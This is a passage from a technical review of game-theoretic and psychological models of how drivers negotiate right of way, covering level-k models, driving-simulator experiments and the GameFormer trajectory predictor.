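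A level-1 driver watches the other car and rules out types that don't fit its behavior. Suppose the other driver seems to be non-accommodating. At the first decision, the safest way of proceeding would score 0.3, and the other driver proceeds, so their type must be below 0.3. Two seconds later, the safest way of proceeding would score −0.2, and the other driver waits, so their type must be at least −0.2. Of the five allowed values, only 0 fits both observations. The level-1 driver then chooses a best response to a driver of that type. In this model, drivers learn about each other's caution, whereas the Michigan planners try to infer the other driver's level.

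Sarkar and colleagues compared this model with quantal level-k and with two equilibrium models based on satisficing, which means accepting a good enough action instead of looking for the best one. In the safety version, a driver accepts any action that meets a minimum safety level, which is either the safety of the equilibrium action or the level the driver's own type requires, whichever is lower. In the manoeuvre version, a driver accepts any trajectory from the same manoeuvre as the equilibrium trajectory, provided it is better than every trajectory of the other manoeuvre.

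Their measure is the match rate, shown in the table as the percentage of games in which the model can produce what the drivers did.

| Model | Waterloo, left turns | Waterloo, right turns | Germany, left turns | Germany, right turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-0, optimist | 33 | 43 | 38 | 44 |
| Level-0, accommodating | 82 | 91 | 92 | 82 |
| Level-0, non-accommodating | 18 | 9 | 8 | 18 |
| Quantal level-k, λ = 1 | 18 | 43 | 38 | 44 |
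| Quantal level-k, λ = 0.5 | 34 | 43 | 38 | 44 |
| Dynamic level-1 | 55 | 65 | 51 | 53 |
| Safety satisficing equilibrium | 69 | 90 | 70 | 53 |
| Manoeuvre satisficing equilibrium | 30 | 45 | 22 | 27 |

Among the models in which drivers reason about each other, safety satisficing ranks first or ties for first in every comparison. But it matches the recordings only by assuming that drivers care very little about safety, with an average type between −0.84 and −0.94. Sarkar and colleagues prefer the dynamic level-1 model because they assume, without having estimated it, that the real average lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

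Low types help safety satisficing because of how it is defined. No action can score below −1 for safety, so a driver of type −1 would accept any action. Taken literally, the definition should give a match rate of 100%. The calculation must have been stricter than that, but the model still did best with drivers near the bottom of the scale.

### What a match is worth

A game counts as a match if at least one combination of types for the two drivers predicts what they did. The researchers choose the types after seeing the outcome, and the score doesn't penalize a model for allowing many outcomes, so a model that allowed every outcome would score 100%.

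Quantal level-k predicts probabilities, so it is tested differently, and counts as a match only if it gives the observed behaviour a probability of at least 50%. Suppose that at a gap of a certain size, 60% of drivers wait and 40% go. A model that uses only the gap can do no better than predict exactly these probabilities, but it would match only the 60% who wait. A model that predicts waiting for cautious drivers and going for bold ones would match everybody, even if it could not tell beforehand which drivers were bold.

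Sarkar and colleagues also took the precision parameters for quantal level-k, 1 and 0.5, from an earlier study of planning for automated cars. Payoffs in their games run from −1 to 1. When one of two actions has a payoff 0.5 higher, a driver with a precision of 1 chooses it 62% of the time, and a driver with a precision of 0.5 only 56%. When Sarkar and Czarnecki fitted precision to the Waterloo recording, on a similar payoff scale, the averages were above 12 even for drivers about to turn left. The modelled quantal level-k drivers in the 2021 comparison therefore chose almost at random, so their low match rates don't show that real drivers fail to reason in levels.

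The match rates of the two automata add up to 100% in every column. Sarkar and colleagues take this as a sign that automata suit level-0 drivers very well, because together they capture every decision in the data. The totals equally show how little a match requires, since the automata cover drivers who prefer to wait and drivers who prefer to go, and a driver can hardly do anything else. The researchers also don't explain why a driver would be in one mode or switch to the other, so the two automata can describe an encounter afterwards but can't predict it.

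The accommodating automaton, used alone as a level-0 model, matches 82% of left turns at Waterloo, while the dynamic level-1 model built on the automata matches 55%. Level-0 also does better in the other three columns, by 25 to 41 percentage points. The comparison somewhat favors the automaton, which may choose any trajectory that is safe enough, while a level-1 driver has to choose the best one, which is harder to match. Even so, the results don't support adding reasoning above level-0, and most level-k studies of traffic leave out this comparison. The researchers point out that most turning drivers give way to oncoming cars, so a model that always predicts that the turning car waits might have done about as well, but it isn't among the baselines.

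One pattern in the data does suggest that drivers use their movements to negotiate. The models matched left turns at Waterloo less well than right turns, partly because impatient drivers crept forward while they waited. A single type can't easily account for a driver who waits while edging into the gap. In the German recordings, left-turning cars were still behind the stop line when the games began, so they had less reason to creep, and the difference was smaller. The thesis describes nudging forward as both a signal that the driver wants to go and a way to learn, from the other car's response, how considerate its driver is. Nudging serves no purpose for a level-0 automaton that reacts only to the size of the gap.

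Sarkar and colleagues then used the models as planners in three simulated situations that often lead to crashes. They added a planner that doesn't assume any particular model of the other driver. It keeps every combination of model and type that fits the other car's moves so far, then chooses the action with the best worst case. This planner and the dynamic level-1 model succeeded more often than the others, for example when merging in front of another car just before an intersection. But they also crashed most often when merging, in about 5% of runs, compared with 2.6% for quantal level-k and 0.7% for the safety satisficing model. The equilibrium models had an advantage because they were given the other driver's type, which a real car wouldn't know. When a left-turning car had to clear the intersection as the light turned yellow, success depended mainly on its driver having little concern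 for safety, and cautious drivers tended to get stuck.

### When two drivers come to agree

These studies test which model could have produced a driver's choice, but they don't measure when the two drivers settle on who goes first. Zhou, Hang and Sun (2025) studied this timing in *Recognizing Intentions of Conflicting Vehicles and Analyzing of Intention Consistency*, without using levels of reasoning. They looked at unprotected left turns at a signalised intersection in Shanghai, where they filmed 210 left-turning and 801 oncoming vehicles over 100 minutes one afternoon. They also studied the same kind of turn at the German junctions in inD, which have no traffic lights.

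Zhou and colleagues start from the idea that drivers consider what their own plan would demand of the other driver. They calculate the acceleration that the other car would need in order to reach the crossing point at the same moment as one's own car:

$$a = \frac{2(d - vT)}{T^2}$$

Here *d* is the other car's distance to the crossing point, *v* is its speed, and *T* is the time until one's own car gets there. Suppose the oncoming car is 40 metres away and moving at 10 m/s. If the turning car will arrive in 3 seconds, the oncoming car would have to accelerate at 2.2 m/s² to arrive at the same time. Its driver is unlikely to do that, so the turning driver can expect to go first. If the turning car needs 5 seconds, the required acceleration is −0.8 m/s². The oncoming driver would have to brake to let the other car go first, and will probably keep going.

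The researchers used this quantity and the arrival time to train a classifier for each driver's side of the conflict, which predicts who will go first. For encounters between two cars, it was right about 96–97% of the time in Shanghai and 86–89% in Germany, though the paper doesn't describe a separate test set. Comparing the two drivers' predictions at each moment shows whether they agree. They disagree when both drivers expect to go first or both expect to give way, and the researchers call these situations the dilemma zone.

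Early in an encounter the predictions often disagree, and either driver can still change the outcome by speeding up or slowing down. About 90% of encounters have settled by the time one car is within three seconds of the crossing point, and more than 95% have by two seconds. Some of this is inevitable, because physics nearly fixes the crossing order when one car is almost there. The classifier's predictions are also only a stand-in for what drivers expect. Still, the result fits poorly with a model in which each driver chooses once, based on a fixed belief about the other's level.

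In Shanghai, the dilemma zone lay around the line where both cars would arrive together, so drivers treated the two directions as having roughly equal priority, and the car that would arrive clearly earlier tended to go first. In Germany, the zone lay where the turning car would arrive somewhat earlier. A turning driver there needed a head start to go first, which is closer to the law. Even beyond the zone, in situations where most drivers would have turned, between 20% and 60% of left-turning drivers in the German data still waited.

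The step-by-step reasoning in a level-k model does not explain this difference. A modeller would have to build it into the level-0 rule, the payoffs or the mixture of levels. The level-0 rule seems the most natural place, since drivers in both countries presumably learn from experience what others usually do. Some of the difference may come from the junctions, because only the one in Shanghai had traffic lights.

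In the German data, Zhou and colleagues also found that the dilemma zone was wider when a truck was involved, especially while the vehicles were still far apart. Cars and trucks agreed quickly at close range if the truck was going straight, since it had both priority and size in its favour. If the truck was turning left, they agreed later, mostly because the oncoming car's driver hesitated despite having priority. This is evidence for the quantal versions of level-k, which respond to the severity of a crash even where the noiseless version doesn't. However, trucks also accelerate more slowly and take longer to clear the junction, so drivers may hesitate for reasons other than the severity of a crash.

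## Driving-simulator experiments on how drivers negotiate

Zhou and colleagues measured when two drivers settle who goes first, but a camera above a junction records only where the cars are, so researchers have to reconstruct speeds and accelerations from those positions and can't see what the drivers do with the pedals. They also can't choose how an encounter begins. If the car slightly ahead usually goes first, that could be because of its position or because bold drivers tend to arrive ahead.

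In a driving simulator, researchers can set the starting positions and speeds, repeat the same encounter many times and record every press of the pedals. They can also fix part of the payoffs by telling participants what to aim for and penalizing crashes. In traffic recordings the payoffs are unknown, which is a large part of why it is hard to infer drivers' levels from them.

### Two people and one merge point

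In most simulator studies, one person drives against a scripted car. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024), in *Human Merging Behavior in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, linked two simulators so that both drivers were people. Nine pairs took part, most of whom already knew each other. A curtain separated the two drivers, who wore noise-cancelling headsets and each saw both cars from above on a screen. Two roads joined into one, and neither driver had right of way. The drivers could accelerate and brake but not steer. They were told to keep their starting speed and avoid a collision. After a crash they had to wait 20 seconds, while a normal run took about 16.

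Each run began in a tunnel, where the drivers could watch both cars but not control them. They gained control at the exit, on average 4.9 seconds before the merge point. The researchers varied the speed difference (0 or 0.8 m/s) and the projected headway, which is how far ahead one car would be at the merge point if nobody changed speed (0, 2 or 4 metres). The cars were 4.5 metres long, so all 11 conditions would have ended in a collision if nobody had acted. Each pair drove each condition ten times, and 28 of the 990 runs ended in a collision.

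Small differences in position and speed largely decided who went first. In five of the ten conditions that gave one driver an advantage, the same side went first in every run without a collision, whichever pair was driving. A sixth condition had a single exception, and in the other four the same side went first in a large majority of runs. The outcomes split about evenly only when the cars were exactly level. A larger projected headway made a driver more likely to go first, but higher speed made a driver less likely to, because a faster car with the same projected headway was usually still behind during the approach.

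Siebinga and colleagues conclude that differences in individual preference matter only where neither car has much of an advantage, which leaves little for reasoning levels to explain. If each person had a fixed level and acted on it regardless of position, a pair with one level-1 and one level-2 driver would have the same winner in every condition. Level-k drivers in a simulator with distances and speeds would also respond to position, but position would then explain most of the outcome.

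Pedal records showed that drivers picked an acceleration, held it, and then changed it abruptly, so graphs of their speed look like triangles. The researchers interpreted this as satisficing, in which each driver keeps a plan until it stops working. This is evidence against models in which drivers continuously optimise their acceleration, even with noise added. It is weaker evidence against the level-k model of Tian and colleagues, whose drivers choose from a short list of accelerations and could pick the same one many times in a row. However, those drivers still solve the whole problem again four times a second, whether or not anything has changed.

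In most runs without a collision, one driver sped up and the other slowed down as soon as they gained control. They had formed compatible expectations about who would go first only by watching the two cars in the tunnel. In level-k terms, this resembles the version of the crossing game in which level-0 drivers follow a priority rule, except that here the rule is that the car ahead goes first.

The setting probably made agreement easier than it is on a road. A view from above makes distances and speeds easy to judge, and each pair of drivers met 110 times, although the researchers found no sign of learning after the practice runs. Siebinga (2024), *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic*, is a doctoral thesis that includes this experiment. It also found that drivers recorded on a German highway varied more, with some braking and others changing lanes in similar scenes.

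### A plan, a belief and a risk threshold

The same group had already objected to game theory in *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023), arguing that it assumes drivers maximise a payoff, leaves out communication, and usually offers drivers only a few discrete actions. The first objection applies partly to level-k models, because a level-k driver has limited foresight about others but still picks the best response. The second applies to a one-shot payoff table, but less to the Michigan planners, which infer the other driver's level from the car's motion, though the drivers in those models don't move in order to send a message.

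Their alternative gives each driver a plan, which is a definite path for the next few seconds, and a belief, which is a spread of positions where the other car might be at each moment. The driver's perceived risk is the probability that the plan and the belief overlap. If this risk rises above the driver's upper threshold, the driver makes a new plan that brings it back down. If the risk stays below a lower threshold for long enough, the driver returns to normal driving. The two drivers communicate through the motion of their cars, because each driver's belief comes from what the other car has just done.

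In the 2023 version, a driver who replans starts from the old plan. A driver who is already braking tries braking harder, and considers going instead of yielding only if that fails. This rule is meant to capture people's reluctance to rethink everything. After the merging experiment, the researchers revised the model so that its drivers hold a constant acceleration between decisions, as the real drivers had done.

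| | Level-k driver | Driver with a plan and a risk threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Expects the other driver to | choose what a driver one level lower would choose | be somewhere within a range of positions |
| Bases this on | reasoning up from level-0 | the other car's recent motion |
| Changes course when | another action has a higher payoff | the risk of a collision crosses a threshold |
| Differs from other drivers in | reasoning level | tolerance for risk |

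Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024), in *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior*, fitted the revised model to the nine pairs, with two thresholds for each driver. For pair 3, the left driver's upper threshold was 0.49 and the right driver's was 0.63, before adjustments for which car is ahead. In the model, when both perceive a 55% risk of collision, only the left driver replans, which lowers the risk for both. In the real runs, the left driver also did nearly all the adjusting.

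The simulated pairs behaved much like the real ones. They crashed in 29 of 990 runs, compared with 28 for people, and left an average gap of 4.8 metres, compared with 4.5. The model also reproduced the effect of headway on who went first, but it underestimated the effect of speed. Sometimes both simulated drivers braked and one came to a complete stop, which no real driver did.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers compared the model with the same data they had fitted it to. They also set ten other parameters by hand and did not fit a rival model to the same runs. A level-k modeller could describe pair 3 as a level-1 driver on the left and a level-2 driver on the right, who expects the left driver to give way. The behaviour in these runs would look the same whether the right driver tolerates more risk or expects more courtesy. The model also needs changes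 before it can handle intersections where drivers choose between turning and going straight.

### Evidence accumulation at a left turn

Models of evidence accumulation are a standard way for psychologists to explain both what people choose and how long they take. In such a model, a person keeps a noisy running total of the evidence for one option over another, and decides when the total reaches a boundary. At an unprotected left turn, the upper boundary means "go" and the lower one means "stay". If *x* is the running total, it changes according to

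$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha\,\big(T + \beta d - \theta\big) + \text{noise}$$

where *T* is the time until the oncoming car arrives, *d* is its distance, and *θ* is a critical value. A large gap pushes the total towards "go" and a small one pushes it towards "stay". The total responds to the car's position and speed, and nothing in the formula represents what its driver is thinking.

*Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles* (Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 19 drivers made 3,800 left-turn decisions. A truck blocked the driver's view and then moved off to reveal an oncoming automated car with right of way, 80 metres away and either 4.5 or 5.5 seconds from arriving. The car kept its speed, sped up or slowed down for two seconds, or performed a "nudge", in which it changed speed for one second and returned to its original speed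 over the next.

When the other car slowed down briefly, the odds that the driver would go rose by about 65%, while a brief acceleration had no clear effect. A long deceleration multiplied the odds by about 4.5, but drivers took longer to decide to go, and those who waited often rated the car's behaviour as confusing or odd.

A level-k driver might take the brief slowing as a sign that the other car intends to yield, but the size of the effect fits a simpler explanation, which is that the slowing gave drivers more time. It put the car about 4 metres further back, so the car arrived roughly a quarter of a second later. Judging by how strongly drivers responded to the initial gap, that extra time alone would have raised the odds of going by nearly 60%. However, the same reasoning predicts that the brief acceleration should have lowered those odds by a similar amount, and it did not clearly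 do so.

Zgonnikov and colleagues fitted eight versions of the accumulation model to the three conditions without a nudge, then used them to predict the two nudge conditions. The best version predicted the pattern of choices and response times, though it overestimated how long drivers took to decide to stay after a slowing nudge by 0.3 to 0.4 seconds. Adding the car's acceleration as a separate source of evidence didn't help, so drivers probably noticed acceleration through its effect on the arrival time.

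In the best version, *θ* is 6.8 seconds and *β* is 0.005, so the initial evidence is 4.5 + 0.4 − 6.8 = −1.9 for the shorter gap and −0.9 for the longer one. Both values favour staying. Drivers go because they start about two thirds of the way from neutral to the "go" boundary, and noise often pushes them over it before the evidence pulls them back. This starting bias also explains why they took about a second less to decide to go than to decide to stay. The researchers suggest that the bias came from telling people to turn left in every trial. Some drivers pressed the accelerator before they could see the oncoming car, and the researchers had to exclude those trials from the fit.

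In the group's 2022 left-turn study, drivers took longer to decide to go when they had more time, and the model needed boundaries that closed in as the oncoming car approached. In the 2024 experiment, drivers took longer with more time only when the oncoming car slowed for two seconds, and fixed boundaries were enough. Details of these models can evidently change from one experiment to the next. Because the oncoming car followed a script, the experiments show only how one driver responds, not how two drivers come to agree.

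### Which mechanisms a model needs

In *Explaining human interactions on the road*, Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared how well different combinations of psychological mechanisms reproduce five well-documented behaviours in encounters between drivers and pedestrians. Drivers speed up to deny a pedestrian priority, and brake harder than necessary to encourage one to cross. Pedestrians hesitate before crossing in front of a yielding car, hesitate before crossing in front of a car that isn't yielding, and often set off before a yielding car has stopped.

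The simplest model, in which people look half a second ahead and choose the action with the highest payoff, reproduced two of the five behaviours: hesitating in front of a yielding car and setting off early. The researchers then let the simulated people estimate each other's intentions from movement, from what would benefit the other, or from both. Some versions now hesitated in front of a car that wasn't yielding, but none reproduced either of the driver behaviours.

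Those behaviours appeared only when the simulated people also considered the longer-term value of going first or second. A driver who brakes harder than necessary makes crossing more attractive to the pedestrian, who then starts sooner, so the driver waits less. This works only if the driver predicts how the pedestrian will respond and looks far enough ahead to benefit. Prediction and longer-term valuation together explained four behaviours, and errors in perceiving the other's position and speed explained the remaining one.

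Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether people reason about each other, because the researchers compared models with and without that ability. The models needed it to reproduce the observed behaviours, but it was not sufficient. Everyone in these models reasons to the same depth, so the result supports strategic thinking but not a hierarchy of levels. It also suggests a weakness in the Michigan simulators, whose drivers look only one second ahead and so may never signal by braking early. Markkula and colleagues acknowledge that simple habits might produce the same behaviours without any reasoning, though they expect it would take a complicated set of them.

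The researchers first removed versions of the model in which someone got stuck and never moved, then tested the rest on people. Sixty participants made 7,200 crossing decisions in virtual reality. When the second car yielded, crossings clustered at two times, one early and one when the car had nearly stopped. Only models that combined evidence accumulation with a filter for noisy perception produced both clusters. In a second experiment, 32 drivers and 32 pedestrians met in linked simulators 1,280 times. Who went first depended on the time gap and on whether there was a zebra crossing, and the model predicted both effects without being fitted to those encounters. The findings may not carry over to two cars, because pedestrians and drivers differ in speed and in how much harm a collision would do them.

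### Sequential chicken

*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) presents a game for two vehicles at an intersection without signs, or for a vehicle and a pedestrian. Both approach the same point, and in each turn they choose simultaneously whether to move one square or two. The solution is a Nash equilibrium in which both choose at random, with probabilities that change as they get closer. The model measures everything in seconds, so a collision counts as some number of seconds of delay.

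A simplified version shows the logic. Suppose that yielding while the other goes costs one second, that a crash costs *U* seconds, and that if both do the same thing, they move one turn closer. On the last turn, doing the same thing means a crash. Let *p* be the probability that the other yields. Yielding then costs *pU* + (1 − *p*) and going costs (1 − *p*)*U*. In equilibrium these are equal, so

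$$p = \frac{U-1}{2U-1}$$

With *U* = 100, each player yields with probability 49.7% on the last turn. Reaching that turn is equivalent to a crash with a penalty of about 50 seconds, so the same formula gives 49.5% for the turn before. Repeating the calculation backwards gives 22% seven turns before the last one and 7% eight turns before. If two players start there, they collide about once in 200 encounters. This small risk is essential to the model because it deters pedestrians from always stepping in front of an automated car. Camara and Fox (2020) add that the first player to yield is more likely to lose.

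The first tests used a board game, described by Camara (2018), and then a version in which people walked on squares. Players seemed to care more about saving time than about avoiding a collision, unlike people near real cars. *Towards game theoretic AV controllers* (Merat, Camara and colleagues, 2019) reports that people in virtual reality valued avoiding a collision about eight times as much as saving 0.02 seconds, which is still very little.

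*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) used a real vehicle. For safety, it moved at no more than 0.2 m/s with an operator aboard who could cut the power, and the 27 pedestrians had to take tiny steps to match its speed. Each crossed 20 times, which gave 572 moments of real conflict. Between 4 metres and 1 metre from the crossing point, pedestrians became more likely to yield, much as the model predicts. Closer than that, nearly all yielded, whereas the model predicts about half. In the best fit, a collision was as bad as losing 3 seconds. The pedestrians may have trusted the operator to stop the car, or they may have been avoiding an uncomfortably close pass.

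The vehicle itself chose its moves as though a collision were as bad as losing 100 seconds. The equilibrium assumes that both players have the same payoffs, so the pedestrians and the vehicle were not playing the equilibrium of one game. Soni and Fox did not fit a competing model. A mixture of level-1 and level-2 pedestrians with noisy choices might produce a similar curve, and the data they released could be used to check. Win rates would not reliably show whether some pedestrians were consistently bolder, because the operator moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to make the next one a closer contest.

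### Whether a simulated driver seems human

In another kind of experiment, people judge a model by driving against it. In *Interactive Driving Turing Test With Think-Aloud Protocol* (2026), Tang, Zillmann and colleagues had 30 people interact with another car on a simulated motorway while describing its behaviour aloud. Sometimes a person in another room drove the car and sometimes a computer model called i4Driving did, but the participants believed that it was always a computer.

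Participants rated the human driver as more realistic and more predictable than the model. When Tang and colleagues converted the ratings into guesses about which driver was human, leaving out neutral ratings, 67% of the guesses were right. The model doesn't use levels of reasoning. It looks for a gap behind the next car in the adjacent lane and ignores the cars behind. When participants sped up to stop it from merging, it continued along the hard shoulder or disappeared, and half the participants remarked on this. A technical fault was part of the cause, but the model also could not anticipate being blocked. The test therefore distinguished the model from a human most clearly when the two drivers had to settle who went first. Researchers could use the same method to compare level-k drivers with level-0 drivers.

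### Separating expectations from timing

No published experiment appears to have estimated reasoning levels from people driving in a simulator or playing an intersection game. The controller in the Michigan roundabout trial estimated whether each of seven people was level-1 or level-2, but only to choose its own next move. In *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023), people drove up to a simulated T-intersection and met an automated car, but the experiment tested a leader-follower game.

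The simulator models can be read as describing when a driver decides, and level-k as describing what the driver expects the other to do, so the two are compatible in principle. The survey by Rahmani and colleagues lists the rate of evidence accumulation and the depth of reasoning as separate ways in which simulated drivers could differ. The model from Markkula and colleagues already combines accumulation with predictions of the other person's choice. But the accumulation model of the left turn also predicts whether a driver goes, without any expectations about the other driver's reasoning. If level-k adds something, two drivers who see exactly the same approach should sometimes choose differently because they expect different things.

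An experiment could create such situations by changing only what drivers know about each other. Some turning drivers would learn that the oncoming driver has been told "the other car will not give way", and the rest that the oncoming driver has been told "the other car will always give way". Both groups would see the same approach. To avoid deceiving anyone, the researchers could record oncoming drivers who really had received one message or the other, and use only pairs of recordings in which the cars moved almost identically.

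A level-2 driver who hears the first message should expect the oncoming driver to yield, and so should go. After the second message, the level-2 driver should expect the oncoming driver to keep going, and so should wait. Level-0 and level-1 drivers should ignore the messages, because neither considers what the other driver expects. An accumulation model that uses only distance and arrival time also predicts that the messages make no difference. The share of people who respond to the messages would therefore give a rough estimate of how many reason at least two steps ahead.

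Parts of this design already exist. *Investigating Differences in Behavior and Brain in Human-Human and Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions* describes a left-turn experiment in which some oncoming cars looked human-driven and others automated. This changes what a participant expects of the oncoming car, but not what that car's driver expects of the participant. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Gill and coauthors asked people for their own strategies and their beliefs about others' strategies, and used both to classify many of them as level-1 or level-2. Asking drivers what they expected would similarly help classify them, since a driver might reason two steps ahead and still wait out of caution.

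The pedal timings would show how the two kinds of model combine. If a message made people start closer to the "go" boundary but left the effect of the gap unchanged, expectations would set the starting point and accumulation would determine the rest. If the messages changed nothing, a model of who goes first at a left turn probably wouldn't need levels above level-1.

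## How GameFormer builds level-k reasoning into a transformer

*GameFormer* (Huang, Liu and Lv, 2023) is a transformer that forecasts the movements of other road users and plans for an automated car at the same time. It does both in a series of layers named after the levels of level-k theory. Researchers who run driving simulators want to know what drivers expect of each other, whereas engineers who build trajectory predictors, as in GameFormer, mostly need accurate forecasts, whatever the drivers were thinking.

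Huang and colleagues, at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, criticized two kinds of earlier predictors. Most predictors took in every car's past motion but forecast the cars' futures without comparing them, which left the automated car's planner to react to the forecasts. Conditional predictors forecast how others will respond to the automated car's plan, but they take that plan as given, so influence runs only from the automated car to the others, as in a leader-follower game. At an unprotected left turn, however, each driver's plan depends on the other's.

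GameFormer has two main versions. The prediction version forecasts the movements of two interacting road users 8 seconds ahead. The planning version plans 5 seconds ahead for an automated car and forecasts the movements of its ten nearest neighbours over the same period. Suppose the planning version is driving a car that is about to turn left while another car approaches from the opposite direction.

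### From past motion to a first forecast

The network takes as input one or two seconds of past motion for each of the eleven road users (the paper gives both figures for the planning version). The data include each road user's position, heading, velocity, size and type (vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist), sampled ten times a second. An LSTM, a type of network that processes a sequence one step at a time, compresses each history into a token of 256 numbers.

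For the map, the software finds up to six lanes that each road user could take and four nearby crosswalks. It follows each lane for 100 metres, and the points along it include the speed limit, the lane type and the state of the traffic light. The network compresses this map data into 80 tokens. With the 11 tokens for the road users, the description of the turning car's surroundings has 91 tokens.

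Six layers of attention then let each token take in information from all the others, so the turning car's token can already reflect the oncoming car's distance and speed.

The level-0 decoder turns this description into a first set of forecasts. It has six queries for each road user, each the sum of that road user's encoded history and a learned vector that represents one possible future. The queries attend to the 91 tokens, and two small networks convert the results into six paths and six scores for each road user. Each path gives the most likely position at each moment and the uncertainty around it. The turning car might wait at the line in some paths and cross in others, while the oncoming car might carry on in some and slow down in others.

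The level-0 decoder has no access to anyone's predicted future, so its forecasts for two cars may conflict. The supplement to *GameFormer* shows the most likely paths for pairs of road users at successive levels. At level 0 the paths look more independent and can collide, while at higher levels they become consistent with each other.

### What each later decoding level does

Every decoding level above level 0 takes the previous level's forecasts and revises them, in this order:

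1. A small network converts each of the six predicted paths of each road user into a list of 256 numbers.
2. The network averages each road user's six lists, weighted by score. If the oncoming car had only two futures, with a 70% score for carrying on and 30% for slowing down, the average would be 70% of the first list plus 30% of the second.
3. Self-attention across the eleven averages lets each one take in information from the others. The oncoming car's entry can change, for example, if a third car is likely to pull out in front of it.
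4. The network appends the eleven results to the 91 tokens that describe the scene. When it decodes the turning car's future, it masks that car's own entry, so that attention gives the entry no weight.
5. The turning car's six queries attend to the remaining 101 tokens. This is cross-attention, in which the queries come from one set of tokens and the keys and values from another. Each query combines the previous level's result for one of the car's futures with the encoding of that future's path.
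6. Two small networks convert the results into six new paths, with spreads, and six new scores.

GameFormer uses the same weights for every road user at a given level. Each level after the first starts from the paths the previous level produced, and the last level's output serves as both the plan and the forecast.

The averaging step is GameFormer's closest equivalent to a game-theoretic belief. A driver who thinks the oncoming car will carry on with probability 70% weights the payoffs of going and waiting by that probability, and GameFormer blends the oncoming car's futures in similar proportions. But all six of the turning car's futures receive the same blend, so the one in which it goes first cannot draw separately on the one in which the oncoming car slows down for it. The network has to learn in some other way which futures belong together.

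The mask is meant to make each car respond to the others rather than to its own earlier plan, but it does this only partly. The car's previous path still enters through its queries. Self-attention also comes before the mask, so the oncoming car's entry may already contain information about what the turning car was going to do.

A level-2 driver in a level-k model responds only to the other driver's level-1 plan and ignores their own. GameFormer's second decoding level instead starts from the car's own first-level paths and improves them. Predictors that use no game theory already worked this way. Huang and colleagues credit part of the idea to Motion Transformer, a 2022 predictor whose decoder refines its paths over several layers.

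### What training rewards

The network learns from traffic in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded driving scenes. At every decoding level, including level 0, an imitation term measures how far the forecast is from what the recorded road user did. For one moment, it is

$$\log\sigma_x + \log\sigma_y + \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\frac{e_x}{\sigma_x}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{e_y}{\sigma_y}\right)^2\right] - \log p$$

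where *e* is the error in metres in each direction, *σ* is the predicted spread and *p* is the score of that future. If the forecast is 2 metres out in one direction, with a spread of 1 metre in both, the error costs 2. With a spread of 2 metres in that direction, the cost drops to about 1.2, so the network does better if it gives a wide spread to forecasts that are likely to be wrong.

The imitation term applies only to the predicted future closest to the recording. In joint forecasts, training groups the first future of every car into one scene, the second future of every car into another, and so on, then picks the scene with the smallest total error. Training that scene as a whole makes its futures fit together. If the turning car waited in the recording, training improves a scene in which it waits and the oncoming car carries on. A different recording may improve another scene in which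 the turning car goes first.

From level 1 upwards, the planning version adds a repulsion term, which Huang and colleagues call the interaction loss:

$$\sum_{m}\sum_{t}\;\max_{j,\,n}\;\frac{1}{d+1}$$

Here *d* is the distance in metres between the car in its future *m* at time *t* and another road user *j* in its future *n*, as forecast at the previous level. The maximum selects the nearest predicted position. The penalty is 1 at *d* = 0 and 1/5 = 0.2 at *d* = 4 metres. The penalty applies only within a safety margin, so it does not push apart cars that are already far from each other.

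In the total loss, imitation has a weight of 1 and repulsion has a weight of 0.1. Two cars in exactly the same place at one moment add 0.1 to the loss, the same as a position error of about 45 centimetres if the spread is 1 metre. However, repulsion acts on all six futures, while imitation corrects the path of only one in each training example. Repulsion is the only term that directly moves the paths in the other five.

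This term is a crude measure of crash risk because it uses the distance between two points, one for each road user. Two cars whose centres are 4 metres apart get the same penalty whether they are in the same lane, where they would have collided, or side by side in neighbouring lanes, where that distance is normal.

The term also ignores how likely the other car's future is and which scene it belongs to. Suppose the turning car has a future in which it crosses in front of an oncoming car that slows down, but the oncoming car also has a future, scored at 5%, in which it doesn't slow. If that second path comes too close to the turning car's at the same moment, the turning car's future receives the full penalty. A level-k driver would weight the penalty by the 5% probability. Because the term uses the nearest position among all possible futures, it is closer to the pessimist's rule of judging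 an action by its worst outcome.

Huang and colleagues trained the prediction version with imitation alone, without the repulsion term, to improve accuracy and training efficiency. In that version, each level is connected to the previous one only by receiving its forecasts as input.

The filtering of the planning data could also affect who goes first. The researchers left out scenes in which the automated car moved less than 5 metres, such as when it had stopped at a red light. This would also remove scenes in which the car waited throughout for a gap to turn left, so the planning version may have had fewer examples of patient yielding than the original recordings contained.

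### Level 0 in the network and in the theory

Huang and colleagues describe a level-0 road user as acting without considering other agents, but the level-0 decoder does not use only their predicted futures. It still attends to tokens that contain everyone's past motion.

Reacting to where other cars are wouldn't by itself disqualify it as a level-0 model, since the Ankara group's level-0 driver and Sarkar's automata do the same.

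A bigger problem is that GameFormer's level-0 decoder learns to reproduce what recorded drivers did. If those drivers reasoned about each other, the decoder also learns the results of that reasoning. For example, turning drivers may wait when an oncoming car is fast and close because they work out that its driver expects them to wait. The decoder can learn that turning cars wait in such situations, and its forecast will then already include the result of two steps of reasoning.

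Laboratory games provide a precise example of this problem. *ElementaryNet* examines GameNet, a neural network that predicts people's choices from payoff tables. The first part of GameNet learns level-0 behaviour from data, and the second part adds steps of reasoning. *ElementaryNet* proves that the supposedly level-0 part can represent a quantal response to an optimist. In the crossing game an optimist goes, so a player who responds to an optimist would usually yield, which is level-1 behaviour.

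They then tested the networks on 26,553 choices in 366 games from 12 published experiments. GameNet's level-0 part, used alone, predicted about as well as a cognitive hierarchy model with a good level-0 rule. They also built a restricted network that first combines the two players' payoffs for each outcome into a single number, and proved that it can't reason strategically. Used alone, the restricted network predicted worse than a cognitive hierarchy model with two parameters. With one level of explicit reasoning added, it did about as well as the full GameNet.

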